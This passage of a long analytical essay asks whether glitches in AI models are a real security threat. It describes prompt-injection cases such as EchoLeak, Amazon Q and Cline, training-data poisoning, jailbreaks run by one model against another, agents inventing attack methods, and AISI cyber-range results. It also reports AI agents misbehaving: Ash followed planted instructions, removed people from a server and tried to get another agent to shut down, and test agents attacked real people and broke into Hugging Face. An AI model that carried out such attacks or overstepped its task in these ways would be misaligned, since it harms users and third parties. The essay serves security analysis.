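| EchoLeak's email | High | A company's emails and files | Reliable enough to demonstrate, until the fix | Data theft in a demonstration |
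| Repeating a word | Low | Memorised training text | Small fraction of replies | Extraction by researchers |
| Subliminal learning | Partial | The behaviour of a future model | Depends on matching models and training | Experiments |
| Odd generalisation | Partial | The behaviour of a future model | Varies greatly between models | Experiments and an accident |
| Glitch tokens | Very low | Little, in a plain chatbot | High within one model | Little known |
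| Missing emoji | Very low | Little | Common in some models | Little known |

Repeatability seems to matter least. The repeated-word attack caused a serious leak although it worked only occasionally, whereas glitch tokens fail reliably and are nearly useless to an attacker. An attacker can discard failed attempts as long as attempts are cheap and successes are recognisable. The Gemini figures show where this stops being worthwhile.

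Control over which data leaks matters more than volume, but volume can partly make up for a lack of control. Nasr's team could not choose which passages ChatGPT released, so they collected a large number. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets needs the kind of control EchoLeak provided.

Access is the most important of the three because it can change while the glitch stays the same. The weakness behind EchoLeak would achieve little in a chatbot that can read only what its user types, but it can leak a mailbox once a company connects the model to one and lets its answers load images. When testers classify an oddity as harmless, their judgment therefore applies only to the systems they considered, and they would have to reconsider it whenever somebody gives the model new data or tools. Willison's three conditions are a practical way to do this, at least for data theft.

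This comparison rests on a few famous cases, which are almost certainly biased towards successes. Researchers publish chains that work, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise them. Aim Labs described one dead end in SharePoint because it led to something better, but a team that tries for a month and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing. Felten's "surprising how often" has the same weakness.

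There is also some bias in the other direction, because criminals and intelligence agencies don't announce the chains they use, and companies can fix a flaw on their servers without telling anyone. Some oddities may look useless only because few capable people have tried to use them, which is Dullien's point about Sendmail and Apache.

We don't know the size of either bias, so we can't use the cases to estimate what proportion of glitches are dangerous. Ye and colleagues don't rely on anecdotes, but they searched for datasets that work, so their total doesn't show what proportion of ordinary datasets have side effects. Tang and colleagues came closest to a census by testing every vocabulary entry in ten models, but they did not measure whether the failures would be useful to an attacker.

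## Human attackers

The fourth premise requires an adversary with the motive, access and means to use a glitch, and the fifth requires that the harm could be catastrophic. Decades of computer attacks provide evidence about both premises when the attackers are human. This evidence mostly counts against the security argument, because attackers do not exploit most known flaws. But most research on why they don't concerns attackers who want money, and some people who might attack an AI system have other motives.

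### What different attackers want

Criminals usually want money and will take the easiest way to get it. A thief who wants a company's emails can set up a fake login page, buy a stolen password or break into an unpatched server, all without knowing anything about neural networks. A glitch becomes the easiest route when an AI system acts on messages from strangers, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, because the thief then only has to write an email.

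Governments want secrets, the means of sabotage and, increasingly, the AI models themselves. They can work on one target for months. But a government that wants a model to do forbidden work may find it easier to steal the weights than to keep looking for jailbreaks. Once it has the weights, it can train the model to stop refusing, and the company cannot cut off its access by closing an account.

People who want help with a weapon have the most direct use for a glitch, because it can get them past the model's refusals and the filters around it. They also have alternatives, such as textbooks and downloadable models without safeguards, so a jailbreak is more useful to them the further the protected model is ahead of the best downloadable one.

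A fourth group plants flaws in training data so that a future model misbehaves. This can be very easy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations and was taught by Twitter users to write racist messages. Modern models learn from much larger collections of text, and one might expect a few bad documents to have little effect among billions of good ones.

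In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One person can easily write 250 documents, whereas an attack that required a fixed share of the text would get harder as training collections grew.

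The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a behavior more useful to an attacker than gibberish, or that the number stays the same for much larger models. A real poisoner also gets very little feedback, and has to wait, perhaps for months, to find out whether the company collected the documents, whether its filters removed them and whether the trigger works, while someone looking for a jailbreak gets an answer within seconds. Raff and colleagues point out that cryptographic signatures can protect training data from tampering. Signatures work for a dataset somebody has already checked, but they don't help if the web pages were poisoned before the company collected them.

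Attackers can either steal a model or trick it, and this difference also explains a dispute over the term "AI security". People at AI companies and in government often use it to mean preventing hostile states from stealing models. Researchers who study attacks on models use it to mean protecting models from manipulation, and some worry that guarding the companies is drawing attention away from that problem. A third use covers AI as a tool for attacking or defending ordinary software. Protection against theft and protection against manipulation can't replace each other, because an assistant in a secure data centre can still obey a stranger's email, and a thief can retrain a stolen model to be dangerous even if it resists every trick. The argument about glitches concerns manipulation, but an attacker who can steal the model doesn't need to find a glitch.

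### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that a common textbook model of security cannot describe the internet as a whole. In that model, one attacker keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley notes that if there were two million attackers and two billion users, each attacker would have a thousand users to deal with. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm, which would be hard to explain if every weakness attracted an attack.

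An attacker who wants money needs E(G) − C > 0, where E(G) is the average gain per attack, counting failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into cash. Both tasks are harder than they sound. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive result on a mammogram, a test doctors have refined over decades, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

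Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A thief who gets into an account also has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so the thief needs an accomplice to send the money on in a form nobody can reverse. According to Herley, the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

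Counts of software flaws fit this picture. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, reports in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) that evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026 for 495 publicly catalogued flaws. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 1.4% doesn't measure the share of flaws that attackers will ever use, because some of the 495 were older and attackers may yet use some of the new ones. Xavier Mertens (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, puts the share exploited at about 5% to 7%, though he doesn't explain how he gets the figure.

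Attackers also use most exploited flaws against only a small share of organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attacks on half of these flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and that attacks on fewer than 5% of them reach more than 10% of organisations.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws, but attackers have so far used few of the flaws it helped find. Of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in software, reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had led to published entries, and attackers had used one. But many of these discoveries came from people who wanted the flaws fixed, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker would do with the same tools.

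Low percentages like these can also mislead a defender. If a product has 100 flaws and each has an independent 1.4% chance of attracting an attacker, the chance that at least one does is 76%. And a dangerous flaw may not appear on the public list until attackers have already used it. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, were first discovered because somebody was already exploiting them.

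Another reason most flaws go unused, according to Allodi and Massacci (2015), is that attackers are "work-averse." Developing a new attack takes effort, so attackers keep using an old one until a software update makes it useless. If this also holds for AI, a glitch may go unexploited only because something easier still works. Attackers could turn to glitches once companies fix the easier routes.

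### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Machine learning researchers have made the same objection. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, who also worked on the sphere experiment, and other colleagues questioned the usual assumption that an attacker may alter a picture only slightly. They found it hard to name a real attacker bound by that rule. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over instead of adding an invisible pattern. An attacker may also be able to submit unaltered pictures until the system gets one wrong.

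In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages, fake websites that try to collect passwords, that had evaded a machine-learning detector. The phishers had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who calculates gradients.

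*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a program that watches a network for intruders. An outsider can't see the program's weights, and it isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attacks are simple changes to the traffic that require no knowledge of the model.

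These findings are a good reason to doubt that mathematical attacks are the main danger, but they don't refute the second premise, which doesn't depend on attackers using gradients. The 100 phishing pages did get past the detector, which suggests, if anything, that attackers can succeed without the more demanding methods.

An attacker may not need to trick the model. In his essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020, reposted in 2023), Schneier discusses a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistakes for a gun. He writes that it would be much easier to break into the computer and swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and the software would not detect the change. He compares this to cryptography, where attackers mostly bypass the ciphers because everything around them is less secure. Even ciphers that academics consider broken can remain usable, because breaking into the computer is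 easier than doing the mathematics. He therefore expects most attacks on AI systems to target the ordinary software.

The comparison works less well for assistants that read other people's messages, where the model can be both the weakest part of the system and the most convenient to attack. Schneier himself notes that an attack on a model uses the system as its owner intended, which is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. He also thinks such attacks could scale better than hacking one computer at a time, although the variety of AI systems would limit this. That variety may be smaller than he expected in 2020, since many products now run on a few companies' models.

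Raff and colleagues quantify the objection. In their calculation, a model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and a more robust version would lose z in accuracy. They favor the robust version by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and every attack on the robust one fails. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is worth having only if z is less than Ap. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, which the formula doesn't include. They conclude that most companies should improve accuracy instead and manage attacks by other means, such as changing the system around the model.

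Raff and colleagues recognise that an error caused by an attacker may cost far more than an ordinary one. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money, but a criminal will have moved it abroad. If an attacker's error costs r times as much, solving their equation for z gives a limit of rpA/(1 − p + rp).

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attacker's error, relative to an ordinary one | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
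|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 48 points |
| 0.01% | Equal | 0.01 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 48 points |

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends largely on the product rp, so a rare attack can justify an expensive defence if the damage is large enough. Raff and colleagues' advice looks right for an ordinary company that sorts photographs or recommends films, but it can't be right for a system whose worst error would kill thousands of people. The calculation also assumes that a robust version exists, and none of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked came close to stopping every attack.

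### When a loss is tolerable

One of the best objections to the security mindset appears in the comments under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky's sequel to his first dialogue. The commenter had worked for a consulting firm that helped companies prevent fraud, and knew that even large, successful companies did it rather badly. This might be a sensible choice, because a company's yearly losses to fraud are a tiny fraction of its costs. Fraud a hundred times as large would put the company out of business, but the commenter thought that unlikely. If security experts were right to treat every hole as dangerous, the commenter argued, the world's financial system should be about to collapse.

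Another reader replied that small security holes can grow unexpectedly, and that peers' lack of concern isn't very reassuring if they have no incentive to worry. This is a fair point about uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how much a company should spend.

In the dialogue, Coral largely agrees with the commenter about when weak security is acceptable. She accepts that for many products it is reasonable to fix bugs as they appear, provided that nothing important breaks when the software fails. Amber has invested in a fictional company whose drones will fly around buying and selling goods. Coral asks her whether each day's trading puts only a limited part of the company's cash at risk, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether staff compare paper receipts with the electronic records daily, so that they would notice a theft in time. Amber answers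 no. Banks, by contrast, can tolerate fraud because they can limit the losses, notice them and often reverse them.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the possible routes into a system. Spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. A far-sighted defender knows every route in advance and chooses the best fixed division of the budget. A reactive defender knows nothing at first and, after each attack, moves some of the budget towards the routes the attacker used. The paper proves that, over many attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender comes arbitrarily close to the average profit against the far-sighted one, or falls below it. The main part of the possible gap halves each time the number of attacks quadruples.

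The result requires that the defender can move the budget freely and that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues say that a reactive approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Most AI glitches today are probably not catastrophic, so fixing them as they appear is a respectable policy, but it stops being safe when a single failure can do irreparable damage.

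Giving an AI agent more authority can bring it closer to that point. In Herley's terms, access to mail, payments and code raises the gain from a glitch without raising the cost of using it. The cost of finding good victims may also fall, since an assistant with access to somebody's mailbox probably has personal details about them. Companies can apply Coral's conditions to agents by capping their daily spending, keeping separate records and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger. Payments may be easier to reverse, because a bank may be able to recall them.

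Valuable agents may also attract attackers who put effort into each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley explains that such attackers need a few people to have very high value and that value to be visible. Most individuals are safe from them because attacking them is not worth the trouble. An agent with access to a large company's accounts and source code is worth the trouble, and the company may make that value visible by announcing the agent in a press release.

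### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, but people have also used prompt injection for their own benefit. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 academic preprints contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. The instructions were in white or tiny text that a human reader would miss, and nobody knows how many reviews they changed. Adding them took almost no effort, so an author could expect to gain from it even if few reviewers used AI.

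An incident the same month could have been far more destructive. Someone slipped an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources into Amazon Q, a coding assistant that programmers had installed nearly a million times, and Amazon released the altered version. The company said that the instruction failed to run because of a mistake in the code and that no customer lost anything. The attacker got the instruction into the product through an ordinary weakness in how Amazon handled outside contributions to its code, as Schneier would have predicted, and was relying on the AI to carry out the attack from there.

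In February 2026, an attack on Cline, another coding assistant, apparently began with a prompt injection. Cline used an AI system to sort bug reports from the public. A security researcher showed that instructions in a report's title could start a chain of steps that exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, somebody used such a credential to publish an unauthorised version that installed a second AI agent on users' machines. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The second agent was not malicious and no financial losses are known, but the attacker could have installed something worse.

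Attackers got much more from a conventional theft. In August 2025 they stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, and used them to copy customer data from other companies' systems. Google, which investigated, estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected. The thieves did not have to trick the chat agent, because the tokens alone gave them access to the data. VulnCheck also lists AI agents and model-building tools among the products whose flaws attackers now exploit.

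These cases support the fourth premise, since people with a motive do use prompt injection and have reached real products with it. They don't support the fifth. The known losses from prompt injection are small compared with those from ordinary theft, although victims may not notice or report an injection. Amazon's customers were also lucky. With a million installations of the same assistant, a small mistake by the attacker makes a large difference to the harm done.

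### Two routes to a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means deaths in the thousands or comparable irreversible damage. An attacker could cause one by misusing a capable model, for instance by getting it to help with a biological weapon or an attack on essential services. The attacker would have to get past the safeguards, receive help that makes a real difference, and then carry out the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which shows that skilled attackers can get past AI safeguards. Attackers have also done so in practice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. This is the company's own account, and the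 outcome was espionage, not mass destruction, but it shows that a well-funded attacker with other options found it worthwhile to trick a commercial model.

The evidence for the remaining steps is much weaker for biological weapons. No attacker is known to have killed large numbers of people with an AI model's help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological agents apparently hurt nobody. This could mean that such weapons are too difficult for amateurs whatever advice they get, or that the cult lacked the kind of expert advice a capable model might provide. The answer depends mainly on whether written advice can replace practical laboratory skill, and a successful jailbreak does not show that it can.

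Herley's argument about the economics of crime covers only attackers who need to make a profit, and someone who wants to kill people doesn't. Such attackers may be rare, but if one person in a hundred million would try, a service with a billion users has about ten of them. Most would lack the skill or the patience, but the company can't wait until one succeeds to adjust its defences.

The other route is to take control of an agent with wide authority. Two incidents show parts of this route. In the Cline incident, an injection apparently led to control over what thousands of people installed, and in the Amazon Q incident, a destructive instruction reached the public inside a trusted product. In both cases, the attacker could have destroyed at most data and cloud services, and the owners could presumably have restored much of that from backups. The same attack would be catastrophic only if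 the agent controlled something whose failure kills people, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, and could act without an independent check. Whether human attackers can cause a catastrophe this way therefore depends less on finding new glitches than on what authority companies and governments give their agents.

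## Other AI systems as attackers

The term "AI attack" covers two situations in which one AI system attacks another. In the first, a person may use an AI as a tool, supplying the motive while the AI supplies skill and patience. In the second, an agent may attack another system unasked because that system stands in the way of its task. Only the second adds a new adversary to the fourth premise. The first makes attacks easier for people to carry out and increases the number of human attackers.

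The security argument is about glitches in neural networks, while most news about AI hacking concerns bugs in ordinary software. Evidence that a model is good at finding software bugs doesn't establish that it is good at finding glitches.

| Who starts the attack | Evidence for attacks on glitches in networks | Evidence for attacks on ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with an AI as the tool | Good, from experiments | Strong, from simulated break-ins |
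| An agent, in pursuit of its own task | Almost none | Several incidents during tests |

### Models that break other models' safeguards

The simplest experiment puts two chatbots into a conversation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, told four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) to get forbidden information out of nine other models. Each conversation lasted ten turns, without human intervention. The 70 forbidden requests covered subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three models, two of them also targets, graded every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

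The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply that scored a 5. The rates for single models seem to be pooled in the same way. DeepSeek-R1, the best attacker, got a 5 on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3 235B, the worst, on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 produced a 5 on 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. Only about 2% to 8% of individual replies scored a 5, depending on the subject.

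When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, scored a 5 on only 4% of them. This comparison is a little unfair because a direct request got one try, while the four attackers had ten turns each. But a model that refuses a direct request will usually refuse it again, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 4% to 90%.

The attackers had weaknesses. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, or lost track of its role and began defending the target. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes obtained the answer it had asked for, then identified it as harmful and withdrew. Both attackers mostly used persuasion methods suggested in their instructions.

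Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which models that reason better also become better at undoing other models' safeguards. Four attacking models are too few to establish such a trend. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet had very different results against the same four, so a developer's work on safeguards seems to matter a great deal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and both attackers and targets have improved since.

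The attacker can be a small model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, describes "investigator" models, which researchers train by rewarding them for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in a target model. Some investigators with only about a billion weights have succeeded against much larger models.

These experiments strengthen the fourth premise as it applies to human attackers, because a novice can now use another model to do some of the work of a jailbreak.

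### Agents that write the attack program

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers used AI agents to invent search methods instead of conversing with the target. The agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with more than 30 published methods and their scores. Each method looks for a short string of tokens that makes the target likely to give a particular reply. The agent proposed a new method, wrote the program, ran it on a fixed computing budget, read the score and repeated the process. A typical run had 100 rounds.

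| Target | What counted as success | Best earlier method | Best method from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter from OpenAI | The filter passes a request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | The model writes "Hacked" because text in its data told it to | 82% | 100% |

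For the filter, the agent developed its method on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested it on 40 others. This was the second of two independent runs. In the first, the agent found quite a different method, which succeeded 75% of the time. Each attack was limited to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre chip could probably do in about 15 minutes.

The other result is more surprising, because the agent had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or prompt injection. It had practised by trying to make three unrelated models produce random tokens. The search method carried over, but the strings did not, and the researchers still had to run a new search on Meta-SecAlign. This is different from two models sharing a flaw.

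Most of the agents' progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and really new ideas were rare. When Claude started with one old method instead of the whole library, it did much worse, even with internet access. Yet recombination was enough to beat conventional automatic tuning. The researchers gave a standard tuning program 100 trials on each of 25 older methods, and Claude beat the program's best result within six experiments.

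The second premise depends on somebody having the skill and patience to search, and humans still did better than automated attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. *Claudini* suggests that an agent can now supply some of an attack researcher's skill, at least when a score shows how close each attempt came. An attacker who lacks that skill could then use an agent and computing time instead. The main restriction is that these methods need the target's weights to calculate gradients, so an outsider can't use them directly on a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

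Agents also do better on exercises than on real problems. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether agents can break published defences of image classifiers. The best agents broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 21% of those taken from real research.

### Attacks that pass from agent to agent

In the experiments so far, a person directed one model to attack another. Agents that share a chat server or mailing list can also pass an attack to one another, so it can reach victims its author never contacted. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on private servers for two weeks, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run programs. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

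One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher later edited the document to add harmful instructions. Ash followed them when the researcher reminded it to check the document. It removed people from the server and sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make that agent shut down. It also shared the constitution with a third agent, although no human had asked it to. Shapira and colleagues report no case in which Ash's attempts to shut down other agents succeeded.

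Another researcher tried to start something like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The target was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. The researcher asked an agent to post a fake system update there containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to steal data and refused to post them. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions into an image.

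If each compromised agent sends such a message to c others, and each recipient obeys and forwards it with probability p, the number of compromised agents grows when cp is greater than 1. With 50 contacts per agent, p only has to be just over 2%. The refusals on Moltbook suggest that p is low for crude messages. But Shapira and colleagues describe their tests as simple and warn against reading much into a failed attack. Several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

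Agents can also pass on warnings. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged work summaries, Doug told Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without any researcher suggesting it. In another test, however, they confirmed each other's poor reasoning. Someone had warned them by email that an impostor controlled their owner's chat account, and both checked the claim by asking that same account. They correctly concluded that the warning was false, but they would have concluded the same if it had been true.

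### Breaking into simulated companies

The most impressive results for AI attackers concern ordinary software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to go from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

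AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a collection of shorter tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. It tracks the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (growth of about 2.8 times a year), and by February 2026 every 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, although the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

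The estimate of 4.7 months is less certain than its precision suggests. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the institute has timed few humans on them. But leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research nonprofit that makes similar measurements for software engineering, imply 4.2 months.

By December the institute had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

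| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

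GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per solution, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

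The tests made the attack easier than it would be in real life. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models start further inside the network than the institute had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

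Even with those caveats, $168 is a very low price for a search that used to need an expert. It lowers the attacker's costs in Herley's calculation, so attacking some victims may become worthwhile when it wasn't before. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and combined what they learned from different systems, which is how people build exploit chains.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to glitches in neural networks. In Zero Energy, the goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, which is either right or wrong, and the software followed written rules. Someone looking for a useful glitch in a language model often has no such rules and no exact test of success. *Claudini* suggests that agents can search networks effectively too, but those agents were given an exact score. Like a human attacker, an agent that can break into ordinary software may not need a neural network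 glitch.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the cases described so far, a person wanted the attack. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that a small number of runs went wrong. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. Other organisations had similar incidents that year. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

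An agent with a task and a way to make progress on it can therefore become an adversary, even without hostility or a long-term plan. But the agents in these incidents already had instructions to attack something, so they only had to choose the wrong target. Ordinary assistants seem much more passive. Humans started most of the actions in Shapira and colleagues' study, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act on their own.

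None of the published accounts shows an agent that, without being asked, searched for a glitch in another neural network because that network was blocking it. That may change as companies use models to approve purchases, filter email and review code, because those models will block agents more often. For now, the evidence for the fourth premise is much stronger for people who use AI to attack networks than for AI systems that attack them unasked.

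### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same tools. The UK AI Security Institute calls AI's cyber skills dual use, and by May 2026 defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. A company could pay a few hundred dollars to have a model attack a copy of its network, then close the routes the model found. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Many organisations have old systems that they can't repair, and he advises disconnecting these.

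Faster search helps defenders of neural networks less than it helps programmers, because flaws in a network are harder to fix. A programmer can fix a bug permanently, but a developer who trains a model against a newly found attack may leave it open to variants, as the Go experiments showed. Faster search is still useful for testing defences. *Claudini* proposes making automated search by agents the minimum test for any new defence, which would at least expose weak ones before anybody relies on them.

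Access to the weights also gives some defenders an advantage. A company that keeps its model private can run gradient searches on it, while outsiders can't. If anyone can download the model, attackers have the same access as defenders, and the developer can't recall copies already in use.

### One flaw in many copies

A trick that fools one human accountant may not fool the next, but copies of a model have the same weights and therefore much the same flaws. Suppose that 1,000 companies each use an agent to approve payments, and that a trick has a 1% chance of fooling any given agent. If the agents are all different and fail independently, about ten will fall for it, and the chance that all 1,000 do is 1 in 10^2,000. If they are identical copies in identical circumstances, there is a 99% chance that none fall for it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of victims is ten in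 both cases, but only identical copies create a realistic chance that every company is a victim.

In ordinary software, a shared flaw can do damage quickly. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer used one flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used AI model can likewise use it against every copy without repeating the search.

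Real copies of a model are rarely in identical circumstances. Doug and Mira ran on the same model and received the same request, but only one refused. Ash rejected a researcher who impersonated its owner in one chat channel, but obeyed the same researcher in a new channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt. Differences in instructions, memory and recent conversation therefore make copies' failures less correlated, though an attacker can look for tricks that work despite them.

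Having many copies of a model also helps defenders, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can fix every copy at once, as OpenAI apparently did with the glitch tokens in ChatGPT.

Different models share flaws less reliably. The attack on KataGo rarely worked unchanged against other Go programs, but a human player adapted it to one of them after a few games. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, cites image classifiers that resisted direct attacks after being trained against them but still misclassified adversarial examples made for another model. Using several different models therefore gives some protection, but less than it would if their flaws were independent.

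### If robustness is never solved

The FAR.AI essay also considers what would happen if networks stayed exploitable as they became far more capable. It treats robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition allows smaller losses, even if attackers can permanently trick systems into giving them 10% more in a trade. The essay's three cases differ in whether robustness is solved before or after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

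| Robustness is solved | Probability in the essay | Main reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A breakthrough, or steady progress as models improve |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for the problem, and AI that helps with the research |
| Never | 35% | Better machine learning helps attackers as much as defenders |

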